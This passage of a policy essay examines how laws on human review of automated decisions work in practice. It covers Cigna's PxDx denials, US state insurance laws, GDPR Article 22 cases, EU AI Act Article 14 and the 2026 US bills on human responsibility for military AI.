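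It is hard for patients to prove that no human decided. Three of the six original plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, dropped out of the surviving claims because a Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx had not processed their bills. They suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the software, but they had no evidence to contradict her statement. A fourth plaintiff left in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to spend the months until March 2027 arguing over whether the remaining two plaintiffs can represent everyone whose claims PxDx processed.

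### How US states define a real review

California had meanwhile tightened its statute. *California SB 1120* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, bars any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna (2025) denied in the lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm", but the label would make little difference under this wording, which also covers other software tools.

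The older rule specified who must decide, and the new one also requires that person to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who sees only two codes and a policy would struggle to meet this standard, however long she looked at them. That makes it a better rule than a minimum review time, which an insurer could satisfy by having doctors wait before they click.

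Other states have followed with different wording. Four passed laws on the subject in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The table draws on the American Medical Association for Arizona, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* for Colorado, and the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) for the rest.

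| State | What must happen before an insurer denies a request as medically unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Arizona | The medical director reviews the denial individually and exercises independent medical judgment |
| Utah, from January 2027 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgment and does not rely solely on recommendations from any other source |
| Washington | A licensed professional reviews the provider's recommendation, the clinical history and the individual circumstances |
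| Colorado, from January 2027 | A clinician competent in the specific clinical issues reviews the denial |
| Georgia, from January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI does not supersede that peer's judgment |
| Iowa | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the denial, and AI is not its sole basis |

Arizona's legislators changed a bill about AI into one that applies to any denial. This was probably wise, because a doctor who signs a clerk's recommendations without reading them protects patients no better than one who does the same with a computer's.

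Rules that prohibit only *sole* reliance on AI are the weakest, because an insurer can answer that a doctor approved every denial, which is roughly what Cigna argued. Iowa also makes the reviewer's organisation attest to the reviewer's qualifications, but nobody doubted that Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI. Data on how long reviewers took and how often they overruled the software would be more useful.

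### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

The EU had addressed sole reliance earlier, in Article 22 of its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

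Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations may be tempted to put an employee at the end of an automated process and claim that the article no longer applies. In guidance adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

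The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a harder version of the problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and explained the method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

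The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The classification therefore depends on how the third party uses the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. Even if a bank employee formally refused the loan, the score had in effect determined the outcome.

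The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would owe her nothing under Article 22. By placing the decision with SCHUFA, the court gave her a claim against the organisation that could explain the score. Data protection law does not govern the Israeli army, but the same reasoning fits Lavender as the army's officers described it. If officers treated a high score almost as an order, the important decision was setting the threshold.

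"Draws strongly" is a vague test. It clearly covers a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it is less clear whether it covers one that refuses 60% of them. The test also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores, which it can only partly control. This seems tolerable, because a credit agency knows why lenders buy its scores and can set conditions on their use. The ruling left the German court to consider whether national law validly authorised credit scoring under one of Article 22's exceptions, so it did not ban the practice.

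### The dismissed drivers in Amsterdam

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined how much humans were involved in Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers. Uber, whose European ride-hailing business is based in the Netherlands, had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that specialists on its risk team had investigated the flags, and that two employees had to agree before it dismissed anyone. A lower court had accepted this in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

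The appeal court did not accept it and found that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act, because Uber had failed to show that its staff had the knowledge and influence to reach a different result. The test was whether a person could really have affected the outcome, and having two employees instead of one did not meet it. Two people who see only the same fraud flag are likely to make the same mistake, as the reviewers at Minab did.

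The Uber and Cigna cases differ in who had to produce the evidence. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies, so when Uber could not show that its review was real, the drivers benefited. In California, Cigna's sworn statement about its own software was enough to remove three patients from the main claims because they could not contradict it. The European rule is fairer, since only the organisation knows what its reviewers saw and did. It is also a good model for other claims of human responsibility, because an organisation that says a human decided should have to show how.

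A finding that no human really decided mainly meant that Uber had to explain the automated decisions to the drivers; it did not automatically give them their jobs back. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers a proper explanation.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

These rulings on human involvement came after someone had complained. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to make oversight work before anyone complains. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while they are in use. These include systems that assess creditworthiness or help decide whether to end someone's employment.

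The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Before the sale, the provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible and identify any others that the deployer should carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

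These duties correspond fairly well to three of the five conditions for substantive oversight, and poorly to the other two.

| Condition | What the provider must enable | What the deployer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Effective oversight during use, with no minimum time | No explicit duty |
| Information | An overseer who can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output | Monitoring in line with the instructions |
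| Skill | Instructions that explain the oversight measures | People with competence and training |
| Authority | The means to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system | People with the authority to do so |
| Freedom from pressure | No explicit duty | "Necessary support", which the Act does not define |

So a deployer could train its reviewers, give them an override button and then set a quota that leaves them 20 seconds per case. A regulator could reasonably argue under Article 14 that people working at that pace cannot oversee anything effectively. The deployer would reply that the Act leaves it free to organise its own staff, and nobody yet knows which argument would win.

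The EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. This requirement is weak, because trained doctors still follow bad advice from AI. Article 14 would do more if it required the provider or the deployer to measure how often overseers catch planted errors.

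A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities where they consider this disproportionate. Because the two people must confirm the match separately, the rule comes closer to an independent check than Uber's requirement that two employees agree.

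Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but a 2026 amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have covered Lavender or the strike on Minab. It might not cover PxDx either, because software that only applies rules written by people falls outside its definition of AI. California's law avoids that problem by referring to any "software tool".

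AI agents pose a further difficulty because they often present no clear moment for approval. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write down rules, values and limits in advance, and specify when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects its logs and revises the rules. They argue that this would count as oversight under Article 14. That interpretation is reasonable, but a regulator would then have to check the quality of the rules and of the later inspection.

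### Why the organisation stays accountable

Under these laws, an organisation remains responsible for failures even after it appoints a qualified overseer. The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, and they pay the fines for breaching them. For a large company, these fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the GDPR, people bring complaints about automated decisions against the organisation that controls the data. California's regulator can fine the health plan for breaking the review rules, and the Cigna lawsuit is against the companies rather than the doctors who signed.

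An organisation should remain accountable after it assigns oversight to someone, because it still controls most of the conditions that make the oversight substantive. If accountability passed to the overseer, the organisation would also have less reason to pay for good oversight, because somebody else would answer when it failed.

The reviewer can still answer for their own conduct. Cigna's medical directors did not face the pressures of combat, and if the reported figures are right, a doctor who signed 60,000 denials in a month must have known that she was not reviewing them. A medical board could reasonably ask her about that. Her answer would help determine her own share of the fault but would not remove the company's.

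Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes new statutes in Colorado and Maine under which therapists keep responsibility for all AI-assisted interactions and outputs. This is fair to a therapist in private practice who chose the tool, but harder to justify for one whose employer imposed it. A state bill that Manatt also describes would instead stop AI companies, and the organisations that use their systems, from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the output broke the chain of causation. States had introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI tools in 2026, but none had passed when Manatt published its review in the summer.

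### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

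His empirical claim is that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, since they defer to bad advice, override good advice and often cannot tell which is which. He concludes that requiring oversight therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have had to reject, and when the software causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

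Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) defend the AI Act in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, but they share the worry. They write that overseers without adequate training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they create "a false sense of legitimacy". They propose improving oversight with clear guidance on when to override the software and audits of the decisions that people and software reach together. Green doubts that better training and guidance would be enough.

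He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the evidence showed that officials could not catch the system's errors, the agency could not justify the proposal by promising that a human would make the final decision.

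The empirical step is sound as a warning but too strong as a general rule, because some overseers do catch errors. The West Point cadets accepted few wrong recommendations when they had a clear picture, and doctors did better when a traffic light showed them which advice to doubt. These results also support Green's demand for evidence, because they show that an agency can test its oversight before relying on it. In a simple test, the agency could plant known errors among real cases, then count how many its reviewers catch at the normal pace of work and how many correct outputs they overrule.

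Democratic approval is harder to arrange. A town council may understand a credit score or a fraud flag no better than the official who reviews it, and the council can also approve a long file without reading it. Requiring proof only for new systems could also protect worse existing practices, such as inconsistent decisions by overworked staff. Green's test would be fairer if agencies had to compare the proposed system with what they do now.

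Defenders of human review also argue that it is valuable even if reviewers catch few errors. It lets a person who loses a benefit, a loan or a job explain their circumstances to someone who can recognise a reason that nobody programmed into the software. Article 22 protects this by giving people the right to human intervention and to contest a decision.

Nick van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna shows the value and limits of independent review. Van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The process took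 seven months and involved three doctors, two of whom worked for Cigna.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, or about 15,000 appeals from 300,000 denials. If one denial in ten was wrong, 30,000 claims would have been wrongly denied, and half of them would remain unpaid even if every appeal came from a patient with a good case and succeeded. Appeals help only people who know that something has gone wrong and have the time to fight it, so they cannot replace a system that works properly.

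The reply is therefore a good argument for having humans review appeals, but a poor one for having them sign off on routine decisions. Van Terheyden could not have persuaded the doctor who signed his first denial, because by ProPublica's account she never saw his file. An agency could adopt Green's proposal without taking away his right to an independent reviewer. It might be better to let software make simple decisions openly and spend the reviewers' time on appeals, provided people can appeal easily and the reviewer doesn't answer to whoever made the decision.

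The reviewer also needs a manageable workload. California's statute requires insurers to give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. One Cigna doctor signed 121,000 denials in two months. If the rule had covered all of them and 5% had led to a call, she would have received about 140 calls every working day.

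## The 2026 US bills on human responsibility for military AI

The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and in the United States the main rule on human judgment in the use of weapons is one the Pentagon wrote for itself. In mid-2026, while the Pentagon was withholding its report on the Minab school strike, members of Congress introduced several bills that would put stricter rules into law. One, from Senator Mark Kelly, would require systems that a person can control. Another, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make one commander answerable for each attack. A third, in the House, would require identifying everyone who authorises, supervises or can stop an attack, and checking its targets.

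### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon last rewrote its policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

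The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the key phrase has lacked a clear definition. It is vague because a ship under missile attack and a drone looking for one man in a city call for different kinds of judgment. But the department itself decides what is appropriate, so an outsider can rarely show that it broke the rule. Because the directive is about weapon systems, it also largely excludes software such as Maven, which helps people choose targets for other weapons.

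The Pentagon ordered a revision of its directive in June 2026, but it is unclear whether it has issued one. The House's version of the annual defence bill would require an update. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the new directive would have to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, which would include Maven.

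### Kelly's bill: responsibility as an ability

Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the Senate. It defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, to supervise, interrupt or end its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law.

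Officials normally use the phrase to say who answers for an outcome, whatever that person could have done about it. Under Kelly's definition, by contrast, nobody has ultimate responsibility for a weapon they cannot understand or stop. He in effect accepts the critics' premise that fair blame requires control and knowledge, and he would make the Pentagon provide both.

The bill applies to autonomous weapons and to any "artificial intelligence capability" the department develops, buys or operates. Operators must have enough information about a system's status and logic to control it. The system must keep records of target data, its logic and what the operators did, so that somebody can review an attack afterwards. Training must regularly test whether operators can identify targets by hand, a sensible answer to Bainbridge's point that skills fade when a machine does the work.

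Operators could also report concerns about a system's reliability or interface without fear of reprisal. This might not protect an analyst who objected to having 20 seconds for each target, because a quota concerns neither the system's reliability nor its interface.

Before the military fields a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, must certify that it allows for ultimate human responsibility. Testers must first try to defeat the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming and false signals. This safeguard depends on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

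Kelly's incident repository may be the most useful part. It would collect near misses as well as failures, including cases where an AI system picked a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired. The Pentagon would have to analyse the reports and share the lessons across the department, so that warnings reach the units that need them. Before the Patriot deaths, a battery in Jordan had seen false missiles on its screens, but nobody told the units in Kuwait.

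### "When appropriate given system design"

The bill requires that people be able to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control, but only "when appropriate given system design". This qualifier, which also appears in the definition of ultimate human responsibility, weakens the bill considerably. Some exception is reasonable, because nobody can recall a simple missile in flight, and strictly requiring a way to recall it would ban a weapon that armies have used lawfully for decades.

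The clause is circular because it is meant to constrain the weapon's design, yet whether it applies depends on that design. A manufacturer that leaves out a stop button could argue that stopping the weapon is not appropriate given how it works. The weapons tester would have to certify the system against a definition that contains the same exception, so certification might not catch the omission. The design duties also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives the Pentagon a second way to avoid them.

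The duties to inform operators and keep records are subject only to that second limit, so even a weapon without an override should leave evidence of what it did. The bill would be much stronger if a named official had to explain in writing why a weapon could not have an override and what limits on its area, duration or targets would replace the override.

### Schiff's bill: one accountable commander

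Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. It requires the defence secretary to ensure that a "designated commander" is identified as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. This commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system and must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force.

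That rule moves accountability up the hierarchy, away from the tired operator who would otherwise be the most likely moral crumple zone. A senior commander has more influence over the pace of a campaign and the number of people who check its targets, but usually lacks knowledge of any particular target. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. A commander who spent all 24 hours reviewing them would have had at most about 86 seconds for each.

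It makes more sense to hold that commander accountable for a class of engagements, as the HALO Act allows, including the rules, staffing and pace that governed them. Investigators could then ask why the final reviewers had so little time, rather than why a general failed to recognise one building.

The designation covers only commissioned officers, so it could not apply to a defence secretary who cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm. It also creates no new offence. The commander is accountable under existing military and international law, whose rules on war crimes rarely cover honest errors. After such an error, the designation would still be useful, but mostly for establishing who has to explain what happened.

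Other parts of the HALO Act are stricter than Kelly's bill. The secretary would have 180 days after the law took effect to review the covered systems already in use and tell Congress which ones complied. The Pentagon would have to "immediately cease all use" of any system he could not confirm was compliant, although the same clause also provides for him to justify continuing to use such systems.

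### The House bill: names and a second source

On 17 July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the bipartisan *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. The bill applies to any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", which it does not define. It would require the Pentagon to have procedures for identifying each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the force.

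Naming three roles is better than naming one, because the person who starts an attack may not be the person who can stop it. But all three roles are part of the attack itself, so the bill would not identify the analyst who kept the target record, the official who set the deadline or the company that built the software. If the Pentagon named junior operators as supervisors without giving them time or information, they could be blamed for mistakes they had little chance of preventing.

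If the military intends to kill someone with such a system, the bill also requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, and an officer who watches a group of weapons from a distance might count as oversight. The Pentagon would then not always need someone to approve each target.

For five years, the commander or operator would also have to verify every target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This is the most concrete duty in the three bills, because it specifies an action someone must take before the weapon fires. Its weakness is that it restricts how the second source is produced but doesn't require that the source be able to reveal an error, which matters more.

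| | Kelly | Schiff | Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Commanders and operators, who must have the ability to control the force | The highest-ranking officer with command over the system | Each person who authorises, supervises or terminates the force |
| Decision-support software | Covered, but the certification rule applies only to autonomous weapons | Some is covered; the exceptions leave Maven's position doubtful | Probably covered |
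| Minimum review time | None | None, but tests may check whether operators have enough time | None |
| Records of each attack | Target data, system logic and operators' actions | The same, plus the designated commander | No explicit requirement |
| Missile defence | Allowed where human supervision is part of the design | Exempt from most duties under narrow conditions | Exempt |

### Would any of them have changed Minab?

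Target records listed the building in Minab as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. A person had entered that label, so the House bill's second-source rule might have made no difference. An officer could have compared Maven's output with the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, found that they agreed, and complied with the law. A recent satellite image would have exposed the error, but the bill does not require one. For fixed targets, Congress could require a check against a recent image independent of the original record.

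A more promising clause in the HALO Act requires covered systems to give operators timely feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". If Maven had warned its users that nobody had updated the Minab entry for years, somebody might have looked at the site again. Some Central Command staff reportedly believed the software already gave such warnings.

It is doubtful whether that clause would apply to Maven. The act covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", and counts cueing and ranking targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. Schiff evidently wanted it to cover more than weapons that fire by themselves. But the act exempts systems that "are not weapon systems", and Pentagon lawyers could argue that Maven is planning software. A separate exemption covers systems whose sole purpose and outcome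 is to identify potential targets. An American version of Lavender might qualify for this exemption, even though the reported problems with Lavender began when officers accepted its identifications without checking them.

Those exemptions do not apply to the act's reporting rules. Every six months, the Pentagon would have to report to Congress on significant operational uses of AI, including how well human oversight worked and any critical incident in which civilians died. Had the act been in force, and if Maven or Claude contributed to the Minab strike, the Pentagon would have had to report on it long before its silence reached nine months. The congressional committees receiving the report might keep it secret, but Congress would not have had to threaten the secretary's travel budget to get it.

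Kelly's bill would have helped differently, by setting up an office to make preventing civilian harm part of planning and targeting. A future secretary could not abolish the office without Congress but could still shrink it, because the bill sets no minimum staff.

According to a report cited by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If so, better warnings from the software might not have saved the school. An accountable commander and a record of who saw each warning would then matter more than anything on the operator's screen. The Pentagon has not published findings that would confirm or refute the report.

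### Time to decide

None of the three bills sets a minimum review time. The HALO Act comes closest, by providing that testing "may" examine whether operators have "enough time to exercise judgment" and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would make that sentence one of the most important in the bill, because testers could then measure how often people catch planted errors at the pace the military intends to use.

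A fixed minimum review time would work poorly, because five minutes might be ample for a tank in an empty desert but far too short for a house in a city. Congress could instead require commanders to record how many targets their staff reviewed, how many people reviewed them and how long it took. The records in Kelly's and Schiff's bills might show this if they included times, but neither bill explicitly requires that.

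The House bill requires a report on how often its rules prevented or delayed the use of force, but not on how many mistaken attacks they prevented. If Congress received only the first figure, it might let the second-source rule lapse after five years because it would see the drawbacks of the checks but not their benefits.

### The missile-defence exemption

The House bill exempts any US missile-defence system and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. The case for waiving approval is strong, because a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can authorise an interceptor.

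But the exemption removes every duty in the bill, including the duty to identify who is responsible, which the military can do before an attack. It also covers a system regardless of what the system is shooting at. The Patriot killed three coalition aircrew when it mistook aircraft for missiles, which is one of the clearest American examples of the problem the bill addresses. Yet the Patriot would presumably be exempt even when it fired at an aircraft.

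Kelly and Schiff handle this better. Kelly's bill states only that it does not prohibit interceptors designed to keep human supervision, so the duties to keep records and report incidents would still apply to them. The HALO Act exempts systems used exclusively against drones and incoming munitions, but only when there is too little time to authorise each shot and death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result. A battery that also engages crewed aircraft would be unlikely to meet those conditions. The act also requires advance proof that a defensive weapon covering a densely populated area can distinguish military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings.

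### Judgment before the final second

Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general who was deputy head of Army Futures Command, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, support the House bill's aim but worry that the bill could be read too rigidly. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, they imagine a commander who authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour. The commander has set the area, rules of engagement, target characteristics, confidence thresholds and procedures for aborting. They ask whether a second person must still click "approve" at the end. That person may have been awake for 18 hours and have only seconds to respond, so the approval may become a formality.

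Wesley and Poynton are right about the timing, as the Patriot deaths and the Minab strike suggest. They also recognise that the bill's loose wording allows for earlier judgment. They want the strictest review for weapons that operate in populated areas or select human targets.

Their argument from accuracy is less convincing. They cite a retired general, John Murray, who said the Army could consider a young tank gunner ready for battle after identifying 80% of vehicles on flash cards, whereas experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. They ask what insisting on a human protects if machines are that much better.

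The answer depends on how many harmless things the machine will examine. Suppose it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile, and classifies both kinds correctly 98.8% of the time. It will correctly identify about 99 hostile vehicles but also mark about 119 harmless ones, so about 55% of its targets will be harmless. Now suppose a gunner who is right only 80% of the time checks each target, and her errors are independent of the machine's. She will reject about 95 of the 119 harmless vehicles and keep about 79 of the 99 hostile ones, which lowers the harmless share of targets to 23%.

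A less accurate person can therefore still be a valuable check on a more accurate machine. The check also lets 20 hostile vehicles escape, which a commander might find unacceptable in a tank battle but well worth it in a city. The benefit disappears if the person has no time to look for herself and simply agrees. The machine may also be less accurate in the field than in the laboratory. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified 60% of tanks, and only 30% in snow, while human analysts identified 84%. Today's systems are surely better, but those old results show how much the conditions matter.

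Advocates of civilian protection focus more on the moment of approval. Just Security asks how much time, information and independence operators need for their involvement to work as a safeguard, and whether anyone can judge independently while validating hundreds of recommendations under time pressure. It also doubts that a person has meaningful control if they approve a system's final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it. It criticises the Senate bills for mostly preserving a human's authority without defining the conditions for using it well. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges Congress to include robust safeguards in the defence bill.

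The two demands are compatible for most attacks. A commander can set careful limits in advance and also give reviewers time to look at each target. The demands conflict only when a threat arrives too fast for both. An attack on a building that has stood in the same place for decades leaves time for both. The Pentagon should have to show that a given type of attack is too urgent for proper review, instead of assuming that the war requires whatever speed its software makes possible. It could often show this for Wesley and Poynton's hour-long mission, but usually not for the first day of a campaign planned in advance.

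### What the Senate committee adopted

A standalone bill can easily fail in committee, but Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so senators tried to add their rules to it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the text on autonomous weapons and AI largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. The text also takes substantial parts from Kelly's bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

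The committee combined the two phrases, requiring personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems to enable them to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Just Security, the main section covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. The section divides systems into two tiers by the human judgment needed to reduce the risk to life. It also requires testing in realistic conditions, an incident repository and training in how to question or override a system's output. These provisions make "appropriate" more specific than it is in Directive 3000.09, though the Pentagon would still decide which tier each system belongs in.

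A second section would require regulations that keep force under an accountable human chain of command, and would ensure that no weapon eliminates human responsibility for its use. The first section, however, treats responsibility as an ability that a badly designed system can take away. The two are consistent only if the second is about who must explain an attack and the first is about what that person needs in order to deserve blame. Regulations that implemented the second section but neglected the first would write into law the claim that the human is ultimately responsible, with none of Kelly's conditions.

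The Senate text also bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and it bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin's earlier bill would have let the defence secretary waive the second ban in extraordinary circumstances, but the committee dropped the waiver. However, the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. None of the Senate's provisions limits the pace of a campaign, and the Senate bills do not systematically require an assessment of an AI system's potential harm to civilians before the military uses it.

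The House's defence bill was less prescriptive. Besides the update to Directive 3000.09, it contained a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which Jacobs championed. Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a common text. On 8 December the House published its latest version as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate released its own version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The committee's rules on human responsibility had therefore not become law, and it is still unclear whether they will.

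## Proposals to hold designers, commanders and states accountable

The 2026 US bills mostly assign responsibility to people who take part in an attack. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed ways to extend responsibility to the people who designed, bought or fielded the system and to the state that used it. For a victim's family, some of these proposals would mean that someone has to explain what happened, while others would provide money without anyone having to admit fault.

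### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an account of meaningful human control that sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The account does not require anyone to approve each action, or even to be watching.

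The two conditions adapt a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people control their own actions. On that theory, people have control if the process behind their decision would respond to good reasons for acting differently, and if they accept that process as their own. Someone acting on a compulsion lacks control because no reason would stop them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines, staff and procedures as part of the process, so "the system" can be a drone together with the unit that launches it.

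In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It flew without any link to a human, failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter.

1. List the relevant reasons. The operators wanted to destroy the tanks. The law also gave them reasons to hold back, for instance if the expected harm to civilians was excessive.
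2. Change the facts and ask whether the drone would have behaved differently. If the tanks had stood 20 metres to the left, it would presumably have adjusted its course. If a crowd had gathered beside them, it would probably have carried on, unless its developers had trained it to recognise and avoid civilians. Nothing public suggests that they had. So the drone seems to have tracked the reason to attack but not the reasons to hold back.
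3. Look for someone who understood the system. The developers knew what they had trained it to recognise, and the operators knew where they were sending it. Tracing requires one person who knew enough about both to foresee this type of accident, though not this particular one.
4. Ask whether that person understood that they would have to answer for it. A commander probably would. A programmer who thought of the job as image recognition might never have considered it.

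On this evidence the strike fails the tracking condition, and only the Russian side knows whether it meets the tracing condition. If a commander understood the drone's limits and still launched it towards an inhabited area, he deserves blame for using a weapon that nobody meaningfully controlled. If nobody understood its limits, the people who allowed the experimental system to be used have to explain why they did.

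The account separates control from a person's presence at the last moment. A Lavender reviewer was present for every name, but according to the officers, the result would usually have been the same if the man on the screen had been the militant's brother, so the process did not track the reason that mattered most. Conversely, a defensive weapon that can fire only over an empty stretch of sea might meet both conditions even if nobody approved its shots. Tracing can lead to an engineer or a procurement official as easily as to an officer.

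The main difficulty is that tracking depends on how a system would behave in situations that may never have occurred. Testers can't list all of these situations, and a learned system can pass every test and still fail on a building or camera angle they didn't think of. A military could therefore claim that its system tracks the right reasons, and nobody could refute it until a failure had killed people.

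Testers can put mannequins beside a target, count how often the weapon does not fire, publish the rate, and restrict the weapon to places like the ones they tested. Some failures will still be impossible to foresee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control are much better at showing that control was missing than at determining who should answer when everyone took reasonable care and the system still did something unexpected.

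### Responsibility accepted in advance

Other philosophers would fill that remainder by agreement. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed "blank check" responsibility in reply to Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap. A person of high standing would agree beforehand to answer for whatever such a weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to the outcome, and would get the prestige of the office in exchange.

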